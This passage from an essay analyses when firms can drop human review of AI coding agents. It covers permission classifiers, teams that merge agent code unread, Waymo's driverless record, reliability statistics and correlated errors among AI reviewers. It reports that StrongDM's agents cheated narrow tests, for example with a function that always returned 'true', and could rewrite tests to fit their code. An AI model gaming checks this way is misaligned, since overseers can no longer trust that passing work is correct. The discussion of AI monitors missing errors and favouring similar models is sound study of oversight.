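A catch rate of 83% would be higher than most human catch rates in the experiments on AI output, but the 52 cases all came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excluded overreaching that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on it. Anthropic also didn't measure what share of the 52 cases an ordinary user would have stopped. It describes auto mode as an improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts and arguably worse for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

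The classifier does little harm when it wrongly blocks an action, because the agent looks for a safer way to do the same thing, and a person gets involved only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier also costs far less than a person's time. A human check on each prompt could therefore become uneconomic even if the agent doesn't improve, because a cheaper check now catches most of the same errors. The person would be worth keeping only for what the classifier misses. If an agent overreached in 1 of every 1,000 actions, a user working behind the classifier would face about one bad action in 6,000, and would almost certainly stop looking.

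### Teams that stopped reading code

An OpenAI team made human review of its code optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, spent five months building a product without writing any code. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote about a million lines across roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents to review them, and revises them until those agents approve. It often merges the result itself.

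Lopopolo justifies this policy by the volume of agent output, not its accuracy. He argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output. The team's figures support the argument about volume. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, and each engineer handled 3.5 pull requests a day. Reading them all at 400 lines an hour would take an engineer nearly six hours a day, compared with less than an hour at 16 minutes per pull request.

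Errors were also easy to correct because the product was an internal beta, with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and a few testers outside. A small L raises p*, so this team could reasonably stop reviewing at an error rate that would be reckless for a bank. Even so, for a while it spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up poor code that the agents had copied from one part of the product to another. It then wrote its standards as rules and had agents look for violations, and people can now check most of the resulting repairs in under a minute. Lopopolo warns that the approach depends on heavy investment in tools for this particular codebase, and that nobody knows how well such code will stay coherent over years.

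*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at StrongDM that forbids people to write or review code. StrongDM sells software that controls who can reach a company's servers and databases, so the stakes are higher than in an internal beta, because a flaw could let an intruder into its customers' systems.

Early on, the team's agents learned to pass narrow tests by cheating, for example by writing a function that always returned "true". The team therefore replaced review with scenarios, which describe what a user would do from start to finish. It often stored them outside the codebase, because an agent that can edit tests can rewrite them to suit its code. An AI model judges what share of the attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing real services, the team had agents build working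 copies of products such as Slack and Google Docs.

Hiding the scenarios from the agent deals with one cause of correlated failure, because the agent can't fit its work to them, but it doesn't help with situations that no scenario describes. McCarthy doesn't report how many defects reached customers, or how many a human reviewer would have caught, so there's no way to tell whether the scenarios did the job of human review or only that of the tests.

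The StrongDM team hasn't obviously saved money on checking. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI per engineer has room for improvement. That sum would pay for about 50 of the running example's 16-minute reviews, though it covers writing the code as well as testing it. The team presumably gets far more software for the money, but the saving comes from higher output per engineer rather than cheaper checking of each change.

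Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the same shift in ordinary practice. When people hand an agent a well-defined task, they check less of the work themselves and rely more on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests and screenshots. This gives the agent some influence over what the reviewer sees.

### Where people are still involved

Other large companies have kept people closer to the work. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the agent or contribute to the change. This figure doesn't measure how often people review code, since an engineer can steer an agent closely and merge the result without reading it, or give it one instruction and read every line. Still, even with some of the best models in the world and a strong incentive to save its engineers' time,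 the company found that only about one change in eight could go through without human help.

A firm may also bring review back. In March 2026, after a series of outages at Amazon's online store, the *Financial Times* reported that the company would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing that rule. It also said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

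If the newspaper was right, Amazon had decided its estimate of p or L was too low, and it restored a check on the people it thought least able to catch the agent's mistakes. The outages are not evidence about agents if Amazon's account is the correct one. Outsiders can't settle this, because only Amazon has the records of what caused each failure. They can't fully check the success stories either, because OpenAI and StrongDM chose what to publish about their own experiments. A team that dropped review and regretted it would also have less reason to write about it.

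### Cars without safety drivers

Driverless taxis have a longer record than software agents, and their failures are easier to count. Waymo tested its cars for years with a safety driver behind the wheel, then in October 2020 opened a service to the public in the Phoenix area with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2025 its researchers published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles driven without a safety driver, up to January of that year. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

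If a safety driver costs $25 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour, supervision costs about $1.67 a mile, or $1.67 million per million miles. If the car would cause one injury crash in that distance and an attentive driver would prevent half of such crashes, preventing each crash would cost about $3.3 million, far more than a typical injury crash costs. A real safety driver would probably do worse than this attentive one, as Uber's operator did.

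Waymo's comparison is between the car driving alone and a human driving alone, so it doesn't show that a safety driver would add nothing. The review question is whether the car alone does as well as the car with a person ready to take over, and a firm can meet the first standard long before the second. For passengers, though, the first is arguably the one that counts, because they are choosing between a driverless taxi and a taxi with a driver. The evidence also comes from Waymo itself, although crashes with serious injuries are hard to hide and the researchers used crash reports that companies must file with the US government.

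Waymo still has office staff who advise its cars. A car can send them a request in a confusing situation, and they respond without driving it. This is much cheaper than putting a driver in every vehicle because one person can serve many cars, but it relies on the cars not all needing help at once, as they did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

### Reliability, volume or habit

The cases so far are consistent with premise 4, that firms drop checks that lose money, but none of the companies has published the calculation. People may have stopped reviewing because agents got better, because there was too much to read, or because they got used to clicking "approve".

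The case that reliability leads teams to drop human review is strongest where a team dates its decision to a better model. McCarthy traces StrongDM's experiment to an October 2024 revision of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, after which agents on long jobs "began to compound correctness rather than error". Before that, their mistakes had accumulated until the software collapsed. Waymo, too, could hardly have removed its drivers without good evidence that the cars could drive on their own.

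The broader data on Claude Code fit the reliability explanation less well. If better models alone led people to supervise less, supervision should drop with each model release. Anthropic used the longest 0.1% of turns as a sign of how long people were willing to leave the agent alone. These turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and the growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests that users were gradually building trust and attempting more ambitious work while the product improved. It infers that models could already handle more independence than people gave them. That may be right, but the curve would look the same if people were gradually getting careless.

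People were also less involved in complex tasks, where agents were more likely to fail. Among the actions of agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person was involved in 87% of those for very simple tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% of those for highly complex tasks. If people reviewed agents more where errors were more likely, the second figure would be higher. The number of steps is a better explanation, because approving each step of a complex task soon becomes impractical. Anthropic adds that experienced users may account for more of the complex tasks.

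Volume is also Lopopolo's stated reason, and it fits the formula, since a backlog raises the cost of each check. But the volume is partly a choice. A team whose agents produce six hours of reading per engineer per day could ask them for less and review all of it. It doesn't, because the extra software is worth more to the team than the errors cost. Whether that is also true for everyone else depends on who bears the losses from those errors.

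Habit is the hardest of the three to rule out. Anthropic built auto mode because it thought many users were approving prompts without reading them, so by its own account some human review had already stopped without anyone deciding to stop it. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* considers the 93% approval rate together with the data on experienced users, and concludes that users have not simply stopped reviewing. The rise in interruptions supports that reading, since people who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more.

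A user who has watched 700 sessions go well has real evidence about the agent's error rate and may stop reading its prompts, but a user who is bored may stop too. Unlike the bored user, the one relying on evidence would go back to reading the prompts for a while after a bad session or a switch to a cheaper model.

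## Rare failures and what a track record can show

After 700 good sessions, a user knows a lot about a coding agent's common mistakes but very little about its rare ones. If none of those sessions ended in disaster, the user can be fairly sure only that disasters happen in fewer than about 1 session in 230. That is reassuring if a disaster wastes an afternoon's work, but not if it costs $50 million.

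### The error that dominates the average

The running example uses one average loss, L, for every error. But the expected loss per task is a sum over kinds of error, in which each kind contributes its frequency times its cost. Suppose an agent makes three kinds:

| Kind of error | Frequency | Cost of one error | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor bug | 1 in 250 tasks | $500 | $2 |
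| Serious bug | 1 in 1,000 tasks | $8,000 | $8 |
| Leak of all customer records | 1 in 1 million tasks | $50 million | $50 |

The agent's error rate is 0.5%. Only 1 error in 5,000 is a leak, but leaks account for five-sixths of the expected loss.

A firm that has merged 5,000 of this agent's changes has probably seen about 25 errors but no leak, the most expensive kind of error. From those records, it would correctly calculate an average loss of $2,000 per error and a break-even error rate of 1.7%, so it would drop human review. With leaks included, the average loss is about $12,000, the break-even rate is 0.28%, and each $20 check prevents an average of $36 in losses.

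If an upgrade eliminated every minor bug, the error rate would drop from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the expected loss only from $60 to $58.

This doesn't apply to all work. An agent that formats internal slides probably can't make a $50 million error, and its owner may learn everything that matters from a few thousand tasks.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has completed n tasks without a leak. If it causes leaks at a rate of p per task, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest leak rate that is still believable, statisticians usually look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

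(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a firm that has seen no leaks in 3,000 tasks can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below 1 in 1,000. The rule assumes that the rate is stable and that tasks are independent, so a clean record is weaker evidence if failures come in clusters.

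If a leak costs $50 million and a $20 check catches 60% of leaks, the check pays for itself on leaks alone when the leak rate is above 20 / (0.6 × 50,000,000), or about 1 in 1.5 million changes. To show with 95% confidence that its agent is below that rate, a firm needs about 4.5 million changes without a leak. That takes 375 years at 1,000 changes a month. At 100,000 a month, it takes almost four years, and the firm would probably change models several times in that period. A single leak would raise the requirement to about 7 million changes.

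The firm also has to know about every leak. If it learns only of the leaks its reviewers catch, and they catch 60%, a clean record over n tasks shows only that the leak rate is below 5/n, and the firm needs 7.5 million tasks.

Reviewing the 4.5 million tasks needed for this evidence costs $90 million. If the true leak rate is 1 in 10 million, those reviews prevent about $40 million of losses, mostly from ordinary bugs. A firm that insisted on this evidence would therefore lose about $50 million, the same as the cost of one leak.

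#### Using what the firm already believes

A firm that cares only about its average loss doesn't need 95% confidence. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a program is, and then watches it run for some time without failing, should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. On the same assumption, the expected failure rate after n clean tasks is 1/n, so the firm would need 1.5 million clean tasks instead of 4.5 million.

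Complete ignorance is probably too pessimistic a starting point for a coding agent. A firm might know that the agent has no access to customer records, or that thousands of other firms use it without trouble. If it held a strong enough belief of this kind, the firm could drop review after a short record, or none at all, but it would then be relying on the belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only 1,000. That person essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. Littlewood and Strigini accept such beliefs if there is scientific evidence for them, but found that software developers seldom had any.

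Upgrades make a track record weaker evidence still. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the program can become. They also know of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. So when a firm moves its agent to a new model, it has to guess how far the old model's record applies to the new one.

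### Aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

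Fixing the faults found in testing doesn't help enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would still fail about once every five years, and each failure would probably come from a fault nobody had seen before.

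#### Faster tests

Aircraft software is an extreme case because it makes many decisions a second and testers can't run it much faster than it runs in flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing would be feasible for a system that makes one decision a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. A coding agent falls between these two cases. The StrongDM team that forbids human review runs thousands of simulated scenarios an hour. At 5,000 an hour, it could run 4.5 million in less than six weeks.

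But someone or something must decide whether each result is right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than producing the result. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a follow-up to their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the judge of its results are completely trustworthy. If an AI judge raises a false alarm once in 10,000 scenarios, people have to investigate 450 alarms over 4.5 million scenarios to be sure that none is a real leak. If the judge can't recognise a leak, clean results from all 4.5 million scenarios are no evidence that leaks are rare.

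#### What large fleets can measure

Developers of driverless cars faced the same difficulty. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the formula behind the rule of three to calculate how far the cars must drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American drivers had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

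However, Kalra (2016) calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the same 275 million miles in six weeks, and expected widespread use to be the true test. That test is now well under way. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers in the same areas.

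Waymo could show this without driving billions of miles because its rate is so far below the benchmark. Measuring a very low failure rate precisely takes an enormous record, but the further the rate is below a fixed benchmark, the smaller the record needed to show that it is below. The same holds for an agent's failure rate and the break-even rate, although even n tasks without a failure can only show, with 95% confidence, that the agent's rate is below about 3/n.

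Outside researchers have confirmed part of the result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Deaths are harder to measure. Waymo's figure combines them with serious injuries, and even with no deaths at all, 271 million miles would be only about enough to show that the cars matched the average driver. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the record is weak evidence of how they would drive anywhere else.

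Coding agents could build up a record much faster than cars if somebody collected the results. If 10,000 firms each merged 1,000 agent-written changes a month, together they would reach 4.5 million in two weeks. The crash reports that driverless-car companies must file with US regulators are not enough to calculate a crash rate, because only some companies publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the types of crash across all reporting companies, but not how often they happen. Likewise, a public list of disasters caused by coding agents would not give a failure rate without a count of the tasks that went well. The firms would also have to use agents in similar ways, since Littlewood and Strigini found that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another.

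### What a firm stops learning

Review also lets the firm estimate the agent's error rate from the corrections engineers make to its changes. After review ends, the firm learns only of the mistakes that become obvious in use.

Suppose the agent makes 5 faulty changes in every 1,000, reviewers catch 60% of them, and 40% of the faults that go live become obvious. With review, the firm counts 3.8 faults, 3 found by reviewers and 0.8 found after release. Without review, all 5 faults go live and the firm counts 2. The firm records almost half as many errors, even though the number of faulty changes reaching customers has risen from 2 to 5.

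If a is the share of live faults that become obvious, the firm counts

- p × (d + (1 − d) × a) faults per task with review, and
- p × a without it.

In the example, after review ended, the agent's error rate could rise to 1.9 times its old level before the firm's error count returned to where it had been. A manager who watched only that count would think dropping review had gone well. The factor of 1.9 depends on the assumption that reviewers and users notice different errors. If reviewers mostly catch errors that would soon become obvious anyway, the firm loses less information when review ends.

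*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses a similar problem mathematically. In its model, a machine makes repeated recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and a person decides whether to follow each one. The person learns whether the machine was right only by acting, so if a doctor decides against a biopsy, nobody finds out. Because the stakes are high, the doctor makes the best choice for each patient and doesn't order extra biopsies to test the machine.

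When the evidence comes from only one kind of case, the doctor may never learn whether the doctor or the machine is better. Under some conditions, the doctor keeps overruling the machine occasionally, never deciding to ignore it or to trust it completely. Under others, the doctor may wrongly come to believe that the machine is better. People who keep overruling a good machine are therefore not necessarily prejudiced against it, according to ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work.

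A firm with human review has a milder version of this problem. When an engineer rejects a change, the change never runs, so the firm may never learn whether it would have worked. If the firm drops review, every change runs and the firm sees how each one performs, but only as far as the results are visible.

A firm that judges every review by the loss it prevents behaves like the doctor in the model, because it never reviews a change just to learn from it.

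### Loud and silent failures

How much a firm loses by ending review depends on how it discovers its agent's failures. A loud failure attracts attention because the website goes down or customers can't pay. Everything still appears to work after a silent failure, such as an invoice that is slightly too high or a setting that lets every employee read the salary files.

A silent failure often costs more the longer it lasts. If a faulty change overcharges customers by 50 cents on 10,000 invoices a day, the firm must refund $5,000 when it finds the fault after a day and $225,000 when it finds it after 45 days. The refund is L in the break-even formula, so the longer delay lowers p* from 0.67% to 0.015%. A firm that finds faults quickly can therefore stop reviewing much sooner. Some of the money saved on review might be better spent on finding faults.

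After review ends, a firm still has several ways to find them, which differ in what they can detect:

- *Automated tests* usually run before an engineer reads a change, so the faults that reviewers used to find had already passed them. Ending review doesn't make the tests any better, although a firm can write new ones for any failure it can describe.
- *Monitoring* of live systems works well for loud failures, such as a sudden rise in failed payments. The open salary files wouldn't change any of the numbers that a firm usually monitors.
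- *Customers* complain about problems that hurt them and that they can see. Many would overlook 50 cents, and few would complain if the invoice were 50 cents too low.
- *Audits* can find silent failures because an auditor looks at work that seems fine. But an audit of a random 1% of changes has only a 1% chance of including the one that opened the salary files.

Rare failures are worst when they are also silent. No one has complained about them, no test checks for them, and an audit will probably miss them. If an agent invents the name of a software package, the failure is obvious when the installation fails, but silent when an attacker has registered that name and the installation succeeds.

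#### Measuring what escapes

A firm could measure how many defects human review keeps out of live software by reviewing a random half of its agent's changes, merging the rest unread, and following both groups for months. If the agent's error rate is 0.5% and reviewers catch 60% of errors, the firm would need about 6,000 changes in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. A firm that merges 1,000 changes a month could fill both groups in a year. To detect the same 60% reduction in leaks that happen once in a million tasks, it would need about 30 million changes in each group.

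A firm can find out whether review catches enough ordinary bugs to be worthwhile, but not whether it prevents disasters. Even for ordinary bugs, it has to find the ones nobody noticed in both the reviewed and unreviewed code, which means examining the code more carefully than the reviewers did. Most published comparisons of agent-written changes measure only whether developers merged them. Teams that have dropped review, such as StrongDM's, could provide some of the most useful evidence by publishing how many defects reached customers and how long it took to find them.

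### Would a reviewer have caught it?

People who want to end review can reply that rare disasters are no reason to keep it, because a reviewer who meets one serious error in a million tasks would probably miss it too. This is a strong argument. If leaks happen once in a million tasks and cost $50 million, a $20 check recovers its cost from leaks alone only if the reviewer catches at least 40% of them. Players of the baggage-screening game caught 27% of the rarest items. If engineers caught the same share of leaks, a check would prevent an average of $13.50 in losses from leaks and $6 from ordinary bugs, for a total just under its cost.

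An engineer who reads 1,000 changes a month would see one leak every 83 years, so the firm can't observe how many leaks its engineers catch. If it planted fake leaks, it would learn only how many they catch of the kinds it planted.

Rare errors aren't always hard to see. Anyone who reads a command to delete the production database will notice the problem, though a subtle flaw in password checking might get past any reviewer. Some errors are also easier to see before release than after. A line of code that gives every user administrator rights stands out on the page, but may cause no trouble for months after release. Human review is most valuable for errors like this. It is least valuable for errors that look fine in the code but cause obvious failures in use, because the firm would find those quickly without it. Neither an average catch rate nor an average loss shows this difference.

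A firm can't use its track record to show that disasters are rare enough to drop review, or that its reviewers would stop them. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that when nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, the honest choices are not to use the system, to use it with limited confidence, or to set a less demanding requirement. They regarded setting a less demanding requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical finding. In 2011, they still thought this was broadly right.

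A firm may be able to avoid this problem by reducing the loss instead of proving that it is rare. Suppose it splits its customer records into small, separate databases and gives each agent access to only one, so that the worst leak costs $50,000 instead of $50 million. The break-even leak rate rises from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 1,500, and 4,500 tasks without a leak are enough to show that the agent is below it. At 1,000 tasks a month, that would take less than five months.

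## Correlated failures and AI reviewers

The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. AI agents' failures often aren't independent, so their track records can be very misleading.

Suppose a firm's agents complete a million tasks a month and fail on an average of 100. If the failures are independent, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 100), so about two months in three have between 90 and 110 failures. Now suppose the agents never fail independently, but each month there is a 1% chance that a shared fault spoils 1% of all tasks. The average is still 100 failures a month, but on average 99 months in a hundred have none and one has 10,000.

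A firm exposed to the shared fault has about a 70% chance of going three years without a single failure. After 36 million clean tasks, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 1 in 12 million, but the true average is 1 in 10,000, or 1,200 times that bound. The firm effectively has 36 observations, one per month, so it can conclude only that the monthly chance of a fault is below about 8%.

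If each error costs $2,000, independent failures cost about $200,000 a month, which a firm can budget for. The shared fault costs nothing for years and then $20 million at once. The break-even formula treats the two cases alike because it uses only averages. But if the firm can't pay $20 million, its customers will bear some of the loss.

Correlation can also make failures easier to fix, because a shared fault often has a single repair. Undoing one bad update might fix all 10,000 tasks, whereas 100 unrelated faults need 100 diagnoses. A sudden cluster is also easier to notice. If the firm stops its agents after the first 200 failures, its average falls from 100 failures a month to 2. This works only if the failures are obvious. If the fault adds a few cents to each of 10,000 invoices, the firm may not notice until the month is over.

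### Why agents fail together

A hundred engineers given an unclear instruction will probably read it in several ways, and some will ask what it means. A hundred copies of one model are more likely to settle on the same reading. The copies also tend to work from the same written instructions, so one wrong line about date formats can affect every billing change. A new release of the model can give every copy the same new weakness on the same day, while a team of engineers changes one person at a time.

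Copies of an agent don't always fail together, though. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often solved a task on one run and failed it on the next. A shared weakness may therefore raise the error rate on one kind of task without causing failure on every task of that kind.

### The San Francisco blackout

A shared cause can also make many agents ask for help at once and overwhelm the people who respond. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area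 and told the cars to pull over and park.

Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or staff, so this example uses invented figures to show how quickly such a backlog can grow. Ten people who take two minutes over each request can answer 300 an hour. If 1,000 cars each ask once every ten hours, the staff get 100 requests an hour and are busy a third of the time. If a blackout makes every car ask once every half-hour, they get 2,000 an hour. After one hour, 1,700 requests are waiting, and a car that asks then will wait more than five and a half hours.

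The blackout may also have made it harder to reach the staff, because it knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some stopped cars blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately.

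People who want less human review can reasonably cite this case, since the confirmation requests caused some of the disruption. Waymo introduced them as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it sent the whole fleet more information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed more decisively. That removes one shared cause of delay, but a mistake in a fleet-wide update would reach every car. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

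### Two checks that miss the same errors

Firms that drop human review usually replace it with a check by another AI, which is very cheap. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one AI model review short programs written by another, which added about 25 cents and 74 seconds per program. If a 25-cent check caught 60% of errors that cost $2,000 each, it would pay for itself at any error rate above about 0.02%. Reviewing a real pull request would cost more, but probably still far less than $20.

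AI checks are so cheap that a firm can afford to run several on the same work. The extra checks help less if they miss the same errors as the first.

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose 30% of each reviewer's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as a fact about the payment system that neither has seen. These shared causes hide 3% of all errors from both reviewers. Each reviewer also misses another 7% for its own reasons, and those misses coincide on 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5% of errors. In total, both reviewers miss about 3.5% of errors.

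Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. If each reviewer misses a share m of errors, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, then

share that both miss ≈ βm + ((1 − β) × m)²

If an agent makes 500 faulty changes a month, two independent reviewers let through 5 of them, and two reviewers with a β of 30% let through 17 or 18. A third reviewer of the same kind reduces this only to about 15, and adding more makes almost no further difference, because the first term, βm, doesn't shrink. Halving β to 15% would help more, since two reviewers would then let through about 11.

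The formula describes reviewers who tend to miss the same bugs, but a reviewer can also share weaknesses with the agent that wrote the code. If both are copies of one model, the agent's mistakes may be the ones the reviewer is worst at spotting. A reviewer that misses 10% of bugs in a general test could then miss a much larger share of the bugs in that agent's code.

### How often models make the same mistake

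Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using Helm, a public set of test results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

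An AI reviewer might work out its own answer and approve the writer's if the two match. When both are wrong, the reviewer still catches the error if their answers differ. On the Helm figures, it would approve 60% of the cases where both are wrong instead of 33%, so nearly twice as many of these errors would get through.

Using a reviewer from a different company helps less than one might expect. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company matched on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on Helm, and 7 points more often on the larger set. Most of the overlap remained even when the models came from different companies.

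More accurate models also had more similar errors. A second opinion therefore becomes less useful as models improve, even though fewer errors can get through overall. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 40% of those. Comparing their answers then misses errors on 8% of all questions. If two stronger models are both wrong on 4% and match on 70% of those, that share falls to 2.8%. But disagreement now exposes only 30% of the cases where both are wrong, down from 60%.

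Shared errors can also affect the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had picked applicants at random. Good recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those applicants too. But an applicant whom the models misjudged had little chance of finding an employer whose model judged differently.

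#### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how alike two models' mistakes are with a score that adjusts for chance. The basic version is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

where two models agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, they score 0.5. When one of them is wrong, the other is then also wrong 55% of the time, instead of 10%. Goel and colleagues refined this score so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and so that it takes account of how much probability each model gives to each answer.

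They then had nine models judge, without an answer key, 39 other models' written answers to 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models were often more accurate, which explains part of the correlation, but the relationship remained significant for every judge after controlling for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

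In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Both studies used older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so their exact figures may not apply to current agents that review code.

AI reviewers still seem to prefer familiar work, though. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce models' bias towards their own output and sometimes increased it. An AI choosing between its own draft and an engineer's correction may therefore choose the draft even when the correction is better.

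### AI reviewers on code

A different model can find errors that the model that wrote the work misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of them. A second review by the same model brought the total to 64 (43%), while a second review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead brought it to 85 (57%).

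The two different models still tended to miss the same errors. Both missed 65 of the errors (43%), whereas independent reviewers with the same catch rates would both have missed about 36%. Some of the benefit may also have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

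These results depend on a program that matched the reviewers' comments to planted errors by line number and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The mixed pair's 57% was the best of several combinations of runs, the lowest of which was 45%. Because Claude planted the errors on purpose, the experiment doesn't measure how often a model overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally.

An outside reviewer also has blind spots. About 7% of the false alarms in Song's experiment were reports by outside models that a feature or tool in Claude's work didn't exist, possibly because it wasn't in their training data. An engineer who keeps getting such false reports might start ignoring the reviewer's other comments.

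#### When the reviewer makes things worse

Xiang and colleagues tested whether the choice of reviewer matters, using 116 medium and hard programming problems. A reviewing model read each draft and either kept it or rewrote it, without being able to run the code. The table shows what each reviewer did to the drafts:

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Correct before | Correct after |
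|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 came from a different developer than Claude, but its reviews of Claude's work did more harm than good. A firm that chose it only for its independence would have doubled the error rate in its delivered work.

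Claude, the best reviewer, repaired 79% of GPT-5.5's wrong drafts and broke 6% of the right ones. If those rates held, it would break more programs than it repaired once the writer's error rate fell below about 7%. The firm could avoid this by letting the reviewer flag problems but not rewrite the code, or by running tests on both versions.

Reviewers that can run code have an advantage because they can show that something is broken. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a reproduced failure, such as an input that produced the wrong output. Anyone can rerun such a failure without relying on the reviewer's judgement, but an approval comes with no comparable evidence.

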